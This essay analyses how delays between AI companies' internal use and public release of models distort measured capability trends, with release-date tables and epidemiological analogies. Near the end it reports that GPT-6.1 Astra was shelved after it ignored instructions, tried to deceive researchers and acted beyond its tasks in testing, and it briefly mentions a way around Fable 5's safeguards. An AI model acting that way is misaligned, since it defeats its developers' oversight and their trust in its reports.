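In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives commercial reasons to expect longer delays. He lists the work that a public launch requires: filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in tasks such as slide design that the company's own research doesn't need. This work takes effort away from building the next model, and Patel expects companies to resent the diversion more as AI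 speeds up their research. They may also fear a political backlash if each launch threatens more jobs. These are arguments about incentives, and a company that needs revenue or customers has reasons to launch quickly. Better tools could also speed up testing.

If delays do grow with capability, the resulting bias has an unusual form. Suppose every extra index point adds k months to the release delay. The delay then grows by k times the internal slope, so d′ = kF′ and

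P′ = F′ / (1 + kF′)

Faster internal progress makes the delay grow faster, which hides part of the speed-up. With k at 0.2 months, about six days per point:

| Internal slope (points per year) | Public slope (points per year) | Growth of the lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2.0 months |
| 24 | 17 | 3.4 months |
| 48 | 27 | 5.3 months |

When internal progress doubles from 12 to 24 points per year, the public slope rises by a factor of only 1.7. The public slope can't exceed 1/k, which here is 5 points per month (60 per year), however fast the internal frontier rises. The bias lasts as long as the models keep improving, because the lag grows as they improve.

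### Reporting delays in epidemics

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. They want to know how fast infections are growing, but they see only reported cases, which arrive days or weeks later. Suppose infections grow exponentially at rate r, so that j(t) = j₀e^(rt), and let h(σ) be the share of cases with a reporting delay of σ days. If every case is eventually reported, the number reported at time t is

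b(t) = ∫ j(t − σ) h(σ) dσ = j₀e^(rt) · ∫ e^(−rσ) h(σ) dσ

The last integral doesn't depend on t, so reported cases grow at the same rate r as infections. *Quantifying the transmission potential of pandemic influenza* (2007) uses this argument to justify estimating the growth rate from delayed reports. Delays can differ between patients as long as their distribution stays the same.

The level is still wrong, by the same formula as for time horizons. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* considers an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, in which deaths enter the records three weeks after the cases. Dividing reported deaths by reported cases then understates the fatality risk by a factor of 2^(3/2), about 2.8.

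In *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* (2020), Park, Bolker and colleagues discuss reporting delays at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A delay that stays constant may leave the estimated growth rate unaffected, though it can still alter the range of uncertainty. Changes in reporting can distort the estimate itself. One study they review used confirmed cases from 10 to 22 January 2020 to estimate that each infected person infected 5.47 others. The estimate fell to 3.30 when the researchers assumed that the share of cases reported had doubled between 17 and 20 January. This example involves the share of cases reported rather than the delay, but it shows how much a shift in reporting can matter in a window of under two weeks.

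*Challenges in control of COVID-19* notes a similar asymmetry. An epidemic's growth is easy to underestimate if the share of cases reported keeps falling, but harder to overestimate consistently, because that share can't rise above 100%. Similarly, a release delay can't fall below zero.

In epidemics, the delay often shortens because health systems get better at reporting. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* simulates an Ebola-like outbreak in which the average delay drops from 12 days to 5 on day 50. The method can allow for such a change, but its estimates depend on the periods over which the analyst assumes the delay is constant. An analyst of AI trends must make the same choice, with the added difficulty that delays may be lengthening rather than shortening.

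Epidemiologists also have better records than analysts of AI trends. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* estimates reporting delays directly, from data that list when each patient first had symptoms and when the health department received the report. The paper assumes that the distribution of delays was constant, but warns that delays were probably longer early in the epidemic.

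## How long companies have held models back

AI companies rarely publish the date their staff started using a model, so outsiders rely on a few dates from safety reports, executives' remarks and public demonstrations. The delays before release calculated from these dates range from a week to ten months, but much of this spread is because the dates mark different events.

### Where to start counting

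A model exists in some form long before its launch, so the delay could be counted from any of several events. When pretraining ends, the model has most of its knowledge but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions well. During later training, staff try early versions and eventually use one for daily work. The company may also send a version to outside testers, and sometimes a leak or an announcement reveals the model early.

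The delay is best measured from first internal use, when the model starts to raise the internal frontier. Starting at the end of pretraining makes the delay too long, while starting when outside testers got access usually makes it too short, because staff tend to have the model sooner. Starting from a public sighting can cause either error. A rumor may concern a prototype much weaker than the released model, which would make the delay too long, and an announced result comes some time after the model produced it, which would make the delay too short.

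For GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, the choice makes little difference. Buck and Anders put the end of pretraining about seven months before the launch in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022, also about seven months before launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. Stix and colleagues say the model was available internally for six months before release.

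For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the choice of start date changes the delay by a factor of about 20. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when reports of a project called Q-star appeared, to the release of a preview version on 12 September 2024. But METR got access to the smaller o1-mini only on 28 August, 15 days before its launch, and to the preview on 3 September. At 14 index points per year, 15 days of progress is about half a point and ten months is almost 12 points. Ten months is probably too long, because Q-star may have been much weaker in November 2023 than o1 was at launch, and 15 days is probably too short, because OpenAI's staff presumably used o1 before METR did.

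The delay in releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet is hard to measure because both the training date and the relevant release date are uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier, so between January and April 2024. He didn't say whether he meant pretraining or all of the training. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and an improved one, under the same name, that October. The delay was two to five months if Amodei meant the June version and six to nine if he meant the October one.

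### The dates for 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company called it an experimental research model and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which came out 19 days after the announcement, was a different model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described another unnamed internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems.

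Such announcements prove that an ability existed by a certain date, but they can't show how long a model was held back unless that model was later released. The models also may not have belonged to the internal frontier. Charnock and colleagues distinguish models that do a company's important internal work from those that are merely unreleased, and a model that staff run on a set of competition problems could be merely unreleased. An analyst could instead measure the time until a public model first matched the result, but this would give the frontier lag in mathematics, which may differ from the lag in other skills.

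Claude Mythos Preview has the most exact starting date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behavior. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners 42 days later, on 7 April. Buck and Anders say that Anthropic published its test results one month after internal deployment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say at least six weeks in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which matches Anthropic's dates. Most of the published scores are for the final version, so staff had a model that good for less than 42 days. The end date is debatable, because Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and ordinary customers were still waiting after 7 April.

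OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations got it first and that paying customers were to follow within days. On 1 August, 33 days before the launch, OpenAI had announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-open problems in mathematics and computer science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Internal use must have begun before that announcement. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to turn its solutions into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a computer-checkable version of each proof.

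Broad internal use of Astra may have started later than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before more staff could use Astra models as coding agents, but it doesn't date either stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then monitored it more strictly. If most staff got access only after 7 August, the delay from broad use to release was under four weeks. If a few researchers had Astra in the spring, the delay from first use to release was several months.

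The date Google DeepMind first used Gemini 4 Argon internally is unknown. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* is from October 2026.

The table lists the dated cases in order of release. GPT-4 and o1 appear twice because they have two possible starting dates.

| Model | Starting date | What it marks | Release | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | End of pretraining | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
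| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Internal availability | 14 March 2023 | 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | Outside testers' access | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January–April 2024 | Training | June 2024 (first version) | 2–5 months | Dario Amodei |
| o1 | November 2023 | First reports of Q-star | 12 September 2024 (preview) | 10 months | Buck and Anders |
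| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | Outside testers' access | 12 September 2024 | 15 days | miclchen |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Announcement of a result | No matching release | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | Outside testers' access | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | Outside testers' access | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | miclchen |
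| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | Start of outside testing | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | Outside testers' access | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | First wide internal use | 7 April 2026 (partners only) | 42 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | Start of outside testing | 23 April 2026 | 21 days | miclchen |
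| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Announcement of a result | 3 September 2026 (selected organizations first) | At least 33 days | SiliconANGLE |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | | October 2026 | Unknown | Google |

The figures from outside testing are minimums, because companies can use a model internally before outside testers get it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training", and that a growing number of staff used them. This internal use probably began well before 24 January, when the first outside testers got the model. Pistillo also finds signs of internal use before release for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, again without dates.

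### Are delays getting shorter or longer?

Buck and Anders argue that competition has shortened the delays. When OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, it was far enough ahead to wait seven months before releasing it. OpenAI has since lost much of that lead, and they think competition would probably keep it from holding back a leading model for that long again. They believe companies now tend to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, so employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders do.

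Their essay also estimates that working inside a leading AI company is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This figure covers everything that helps an AI safety researcher, including training methods and how companies handle safety problems, so it is not an estimate of the release delay. They consider early knowledge of capabilities a secondary part of it.

Since late 2024, the time from outside testers' first involvement to a model's launch has gone up and down without a clear trend. For OpenAI's main models, it fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to 2.5 months for GPT-4o, four weeks for GPT-5 and three weeks for GPT-5.5, which seems to support the argument. But o1-mini had only 15 days in 2024, and METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days around its launch in February 2025.

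They may also reflect how companies treat testers more than how long they hold models. Anthropic described the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as on "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A company can give testers less time, or more by bringing them in earlier, without changing how long its own staff use the model before release.

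Companies would have to hold some models back longer to give testers the time that European guidance recommends. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the releases since 2025 in the table, only GPT-5 had that much time between the testers' first access and the launch, at exactly four weeks.

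Several events in 2026 point toward longer delays. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI also told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes alignment tests and monitoring for models in internal use, and protections against misuse for released models. If the company adds the protections against misuse only after staff start using a model, that work lengthens the release delay.

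Slower releases don't always mean a longer lag between internal and public models, because some of OpenAI's measures slowed training too. In August it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's statements don't separate delays in training from delays between first use and launch. The only figure for the time between first use and launch is at least 33 days for Astra, so that delay could be much shorter than GPT-4's or just as long.

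The two views conflict less than they seem to. Buck and Anders expect shorter delays while the race is close, but they expect delays to grow again if one company pulls far ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. That company would then feel less pressure to release them. In the 2026 cases, companies held models back for a different reason, the danger the models posed, which can also apply in a close race.

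In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether AI companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that companies would never sell their largest models and would instead use them to train cheaper ones for customers. Analysts would then have to infer the frontier lag from the cheaper models' abilities. These expectations concern future models, so they are weak evidence of whether delays had grown by 2026.

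### How far the delays could have tilted the trend

The formula for a changing lag needs only the lag at each end of a window. The release delays in the table can serve as these lags, because a record-setting model's release delay equals the lag on the day it comes out. This assumes no competitor reached the same capability internally before the company that released the model. If one did, the industry's lag was longer than the release delay.

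The next table applies the formula to three periods, using two sets of starting dates for two of them. No model from June 2026 has a usable date, so the table uses the six weeks for Mythos Preview as that month's lag.

| Period | Lag at start and end | Starting dates used | Error in the public slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to September 2024 | 7 and 10 months | GPT-4's pretraining, Q-star reports | 17% too low |
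| March 2023 to September 2024 | 7 and 0.5 months | Testers' first involvement with GPT-4 and o1-mini | 36% too high |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | 10 and 1.4 months | Q-star reports, internal use of Mythos Preview | 41% too high |
| September 2024 to June 2026 | 0.5 and 1.4 months | Testers' access to o1-mini, internal use of Mythos Preview | 4% too low |
| March 2023 to September 2026 | 6 and 1.1 months | Internal use of GPT-4, announcement of Astra's results | 12% too high |

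In both of the shorter periods, whether the public trend was too steep or too flat depends on when o1 was first available inside OpenAI. Epoch AI measured a public slope of 14 points per year from September 2024 to June 2026. If OpenAI had a model as good as o1 ten months before launch, the internal frontier rose only about 10 points per year over that period. If nobody at OpenAI used o1 before METR got o1-mini, it rose almost 15. The true figure is probably in between. Assuming a delay of four months for o1, the internal slope was 12.5 points per year, so the public slope was 12% too high.

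The figure for the whole period from GPT-4 to Astra is more reliable. OpenAI reported GPT-4's six-month lag, and the lag can't have shrunk by more than six months. Even if OpenAI had released Astra on the day its staff first used it, the public slope over those 42 months would have been only 14% too high. If staff used Astra for three months before launch, the public slope was 7% too high. These numbers would change if a competitor had matched GPT-4 internally long before OpenAI released it, but the table contains no evidence of that.

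Shorter delays could explain only a small part of the bend that Epoch AI found in April 2024, when the public slope rose by a factor of 1.85. To produce the whole bend, the delay would have had to shrink by about 17 months over the next 20 months, and no delay in the table is that long. A drop from 2.5 months for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 11 days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would make the later slope about 10% too high, and correcting for that would lower the ratio only to about 1.7.

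Changing release delays more likely exaggerated a real speed-up than produced the whole bend. They could explain all of it only if the lag grew from about five months to ten between December 2021 and April 2024, flattening the early part of the line, and then fell to zero by the end of 2025, steepening the rest. A ten-month lag around the time of the bend is plausible only if Q-star was already about as good as o1 in November 2023.

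Estimates for 2026 are less certain because they cover shorter periods. The releases of Mythos Preview and Astra were 149 days apart. If internal use of Astra began on 1 August, the lag shrank by nine days over that time and the public slope was 6% too high. If it began on 1 June, the lag grew by 52 days and the slope was 35% too low. These dates therefore don't show which way to correct the public trend when judging whether progress sped up over the summer of 2026.

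The table could also mislead someone correcting Anthropic's slope between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because its lags for the two models start from different events. The 12 days listed for Opus 4.6 run from outside testers' access, while the 42 for Mythos Preview run from internal use. If the lag really grew by a month between the two releases, the true slope was about twice the measured one. But if Anthropic's staff also had Opus 4.6 for six weeks before launch, which fits the company's description of the model's use during late-stage training, the lag didn't change and the slope needs no correction.

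Few data points support any of these estimates. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are the only models in the table whose delay is measured from internal use and comes from the company itself. They belong to different companies, their releases are three years apart, and one of them went only to partners. Two delays are not enough to tell whether the lag fell steadily, dropped suddenly or rose and fell in between. Delays can also differ widely between one company's products at the same time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI finished its speech generator Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't make it available until early 2024. That delay of more than a year was about twice as long as GPT-4's.

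If the date of each model's first internal use is uncertain by three months in either direction, the change in lag between two models is uncertain by up to six months. That makes the measured slope uncertain by up to half over a one-year window, a quarter over two years, and 14% over the 42 months from GPT-4 to Astra.

Regulation may provide better dates. Buck and Anders mention a California law, SB 53, under which companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally. The date of each report would show roughly when internal use began, but outsiders would know it only if the companies or the state published it.

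## Releases timed to rivals, restricted or cancelled

Release delays can distort a public trend even if they don't grow or shrink steadily. Companies move launches by days or weeks in response to rivals, limit some models to selected customers and cancel others. Only some of these decisions change the trend's slope, and the change lasts as long as they continue.

### Irregular delays

Suppose release delays vary at random around a constant average. Let s be the date when a model comes into internal use, d its release delay, and r = s + d its release date. If the model's score is c + bs, a least-squares line through the scores and release dates has the slope

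fitted slope = cov(r, score) / var(r) = b · var(s) / (var(s) + var(d))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together. The formula assumes that the length of a delay is unrelated to the date of first use. If delays vary at all, the fraction is below 1 and the line is too flat, an effect statisticians call regression dilution. Random delays spread the points out along the date axis, so the same gain in capability seems to take longer. Random errors in the scores don't flatten the line, because they push points up about as often as down at every date.

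If companies finish models at an even pace over W months, var(s) is W²/12. If d has a standard deviation of two months, var(d) is 4. Over 24 months, var(s) is 48, so the fitted slope is 48/52 of the true slope, or about 8% too low. Over 12 months, var(s) is 12, and the fitted slope is 25% too low.

| Length of window | Slope too low if delays vary by 1 month | By 2 months | By 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
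| 1 year | 8% | 25% | 43% |
| 2 years | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 years | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

A longer window reduces this bias faster than it reduces the bias from a one-time change in the lag. Extending the window from one year to two years halves the effect of a one-time change but cuts an 8% dilution to 2%.

The known delays since 2025 range from 7 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 42 days for Claude Mythos Preview, with a standard deviation of about two weeks. Most are minimums, so the true delays could vary more. If the true standard deviation is one month, dilution is a serious concern only for windows of about a year or less.

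The bias arises at the two ends of the window. The earliest releases include too many models with short delays, because models that companies finished in the same weeks but held longer appear later. The last releases include too many with long delays, because the sample leaves out newer models that would have launched at the same time after a short wait. If an analyst instead takes every model released between two dates from a long, steady stream, the mix of short and long delays stays the same throughout and the slope is correct on average, as with reporting delays in an epidemic.

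Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models falls between these two cases. It starts with the first models of a new kind, which tend to be those released after short delays, but it ends at a release date, where this bias doesn't arise. Over the line's 21 months, delays that vary by two months would lower the slope by less than 10%.

Dropping models that set no record can also reduce the bias. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every month and delays releases alternately by one month and five months. Each model delayed five months launches after a stronger one, so it never sets a record. The remaining models are all delayed by one month, so their trend line has the correct slope but is one month late. If models are many months apart, however, delays rarely change the launch order, and dropping models that set no record has little effect.

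Even an unbiased method can give the wrong slope by chance. With eight models over two years and delays that vary by two months, the slope is typically off by roughly 10% in either direction.

### Launches that answer a rival

Competing companies often release models close together. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the competition, and the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. That April, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out within 16 days.

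Of these releases, GPT-5.2 is the most likely to have been hurried. The dates alone don't show whether the others were, because a company may also hold a finished model until a rival releases one. Both practices lead to launches that are close together, but hurrying shortens the delay before release, while holding a model back lengthens it.

A single hurried launch looks like a speed-up followed by a slowdown. Suppose a company's models improve by 12 points per year and it launches one every four months, each 4 points better than the last. If the second model comes out a month early, released models improve at 16 points per year for three months and then at 9.6 for five. The slope over the full eight months is still 12. If every later model also comes out a month ahead of the original schedule, the slope is 16 for the first interval and 12 from then on. A line fitted to the first year's launches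 would be about 8% too steep.

A company can also hurry a release by launching an earlier, weaker version of the model. The point on the chart then moves left and down, roughly along the trend line, so the slope barely changes.

Pressure from rivals can't make an unfinished model ready. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule. Google released smaller, cheaper models instead, and executives at rival companies publicly mocked them. Problems in training or development hold back the internal frontier too, so they don't distort the slope of the public trend.

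The intervals between launches have become shorter, at least at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 came 70 days after that. Anthropic then released Opus 4.8 and, on 24 July, Opus 5, at an average interval of 50 days. At OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed GPT-6 Astra within the same month. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

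Shorter intervals don't require shorter delays. A company that launches twice as often may still use each model for two months first. But customers do get new capabilities sooner on average. If every launch sets a record and launches are an interval I apart, the frontier lag climbs from the release delay d to d + I between launches, so

average lag = d + I / 2

Shortening the interval between launches from 70 days to 50 reduces the average lag by 10 days. This doesn't affect a line fitted only through launch dates, because the lag on those days is still d. A chart of the best available model on each day would rise slightly too fast while the interval was shortening.

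### A leader that releases only enough to stay ahead

The timing of releases could also hide fast progress for years. Suppose a leading company improves by 20 points per year and its nearest rival by 12. The rival releases each model as soon as it is ready. The leader launches a new model only when the rival is about to catch up, and makes it barely better than the rival's.

| Year | Leader's internal frontier | Public frontier | Hidden gap | Frontier lag |
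|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 points | 0 months |
| 1 | 170 | 162 | 8 points | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 190 | 174 | 16 points | 9.6 months |
| 3 | 210 | 186 | 24 points | 14.4 months |

The public line rises 12 points per year even though the leader sets every record. The lag grows by 0.4 months per month, so the public line rises at 1 − L′ = 0.6 times the leader's pace of 20 points per year. If the leader doubled its pace to 40 points per year, the public line would still rise by 12. In the other cases so far, a speed-up eventually appears on the public chart in some form, but here the chart contains no information about the leader's pace.

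The true public slope could be even lower. If the leader withheld its best models, the rival could not copy them or train on their output, and would probably improve by less than 12 points per year.

Events in April 2026 briefly resembled this pattern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it gave the stronger Mythos Preview to selected partners only. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Opus 4.7 beat its competitors GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several important benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview.

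Anthropic's next release is evidence against a strategy of rationing. On 9 June it made Claude Fable 5 generally available, although a weaker model would have kept it ahead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark as 72.9%, against 64.3% for GPT-5.5, the previous best. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and it released a comparable model once it considered its safeguards strong enough.

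The strategy also requires a lead that lasts, and Axios describes leads in the industry as "fickle and short-lived". At the rates in the example, a lead that lasts six months hides only 4 points. If a rival then catches up, the leader has every reason to launch its best model immediately, revealing the whole hidden gap. In year 2 of the example, that would raise the public frontier from 174 to 190 in a day. The jump would look like a breakthrough, but a line drawn from year 0 to the day after the launch would have the leader's true slope of 20.

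### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "public"

Analysts can count a restricted release such as Mythos Preview as public from the day partners got it, 7 April 2026, or not count it as public at all.

Anthropic's measured rate of progress depends heavily on whether Mythos Preview, which is not generally available, is counted. The company fitted a line to the AECI scores of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points per year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the extended line, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.5 lay on the line in November 2025, Anthropic's generally available models improved by about 16 points per year from then until Opus 4.7, only slightly faster than before. With Mythos Preview as the endpoint, the figure is about 29, roughly twice the earlier rate and close to the 28.8 that Anthropic calculated for progress since Opus 4.5.

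Neither chart settles how fast Anthropic's research was advancing. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's position above the line to its larger size and probably a longer wait before evaluation. If so, a chart of Anthropic's models should have two lines, one for the Opus models and a higher one for the larger Mythos models. Going from the Opus line to the Mythos line looks like a steep climb, even if each line has an ordinary slope. When Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, came out in June, thezvi observed that the Mythos line was still ahead but the gap was not accelerating.

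Scores that Anthropic published in May and July suggest that the general public soon caught up. The May and July scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so only scores from the same month are directly comparable.

| Model | Who could use it | AECI score | Date of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General public | 154.1 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General public | 155.5 | May 2026 |
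| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 158.3 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | 161.3 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | General public | 162.1 | July 2026 |

In the May scores, which Anthropic based on only 11 benchmarks, Opus 4.8 reduced the gap from 4.2 points to 2.8. By July, Opus 5 was level with Mythos 5, as their scores differed by 0.8 points, far less than the uncertainty in either. Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic saw no sign of another change in slope after the one at Mythos Preview, but called the picture inconclusive.

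If only generally available models count, the restriction delayed the gain but did not prevent it. Fable 5 came out 63 days after partners got Mythos Preview and 105 days after Anthropic's staff first had that model. A trend line through generally available models is therefore too flat if it ends in early June, and too steep if it starts in late April and ends in mid-June. A line that starts well before April and ends well after June has nearly the same slope whether or not restricted models are included.

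Fable 5's position on the vertical axis is also debatable. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen its conversations and pass certain requests, mainly about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions, but a benchmark made up mostly of such requests would measure Opus 4.8. thezvi argues that the resulting lower scores should stand because they reflect what customers can do with the product.

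That rule is sensible for measuring the public frontier, but it makes the public version of a model weaker than the internal one. If new safeguards lower recent models' measured scores by 2 points and models from a year earlier had no such safeguards, comparing the two understates the slope by 2 points per year. Once every model in the window has similar safeguards, only the level is too low.

### A model withdrawn three days after launch

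On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

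The government relaxed the order in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations could use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models.

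The withdrawal doesn't change a standard chart, because Fable 5's record stands even while nobody can use the model. A chart of what customers could use each day would rise on 9 June, fall back on 12 June and rise again on 1 July. The two charts agree from July onward, so the withdrawal has almost no effect on a slope measured over a year.

Epoch AI had enough results to rank Fable 5 first on its index, but according to thezvi, the model disappeared before Epoch could finish its tests. A newly released record-setter is the most important data point for judging a recent change of pace, and this one was unusually uncertain.

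Government reviews could add a more regular delay. In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary program in which companies offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. After the government asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, Altman said publicly that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". If reviews delay every launch by a full month, the public slope is 8% too low when measured over a year that includes the change, but not afterwards.

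### Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for a much shorter time, 13 days. It announced the model on 28 October 2026, two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, the first users were cybersecurity defenders, and Google promised broader access "as soon as possible" without giving a date. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

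At 14 points per year, the 13 days between Carbon's announcement and its general release amount to half a point, which is too little to matter in a long-run trend. But they matter a lot for the comparison with Argon. The two announcements were 14 days apart. Measuring from Argon's announcement to Carbon's general release makes the interval 27 days and cuts the apparent slope almost in half. An analyst can use either kind of date, but should use the same kind for every model.

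In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody but OpenAI's testers used the model, which the company had planned to launch in October. Gangwar writes that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

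Cancelling a model distorts the slope less than delaying it would. Removing a point from a straight line leaves the slope unchanged, whereas moving one to a later date flattens or steepens the fitted line, depending on where the point is. Suppose a company finishes models with scores of 150, 154 and 158 at three-month intervals and cancels the second. The public frontier stays at 150 for six months instead of three, then jumps to 158. The slope from the first model to the third is still 16 points per year.

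This result depends on the third model arriving on time. If the company has to fix the same faults in that model before it can use or release it, the internal frontier is delayed too, and the flatter public line is partly accurate. The cancellation widens the gap between the internal and public frontiers only if staff use the cancelled model, and a model that deceives its developers and oversteps its permissions may not be much use to them.

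Repeated cancellations distort the public trend more if companies cancel the strongest models rather than a random selection. Scores scatter around the trend line, and if the models above it are also the ones that fail safety tests, the line fitted to released models passes through the weaker ones. This lowers the trend's level at first, and also lowers its slope if companies reject a growing share of strong models over time. One cancelled model and one restricted model above the trend are too few to establish such a pattern.

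### Why companies withhold models and why they sell them

Whether the distortions of 2026 remain temporary depends on why companies withhold models. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue that the incentive to withhold models grows as they become better at AI research, because a company that sells such a model gives its competitors the same research tool. They expect the gap between internal and public capabilities to widen and some important systems never to be released. In 2025, Google already had a coding assistant trained on its private data and available only to its own engineers.

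The interview study in which half of 20 researchers expected companies to keep research-capable models internal also recorded the participants' reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, counted how many of 25 interviews mentioned each one:

| Reasons to withhold | Interviews | Reasons to release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
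| Competitors would benefit | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Scarce computing power is worth more for internal research | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Others could misuse or copy the model | 6 | Company culture and business model | 6 |
| | | Customers can use it in fields the company doesn't know | 4 |
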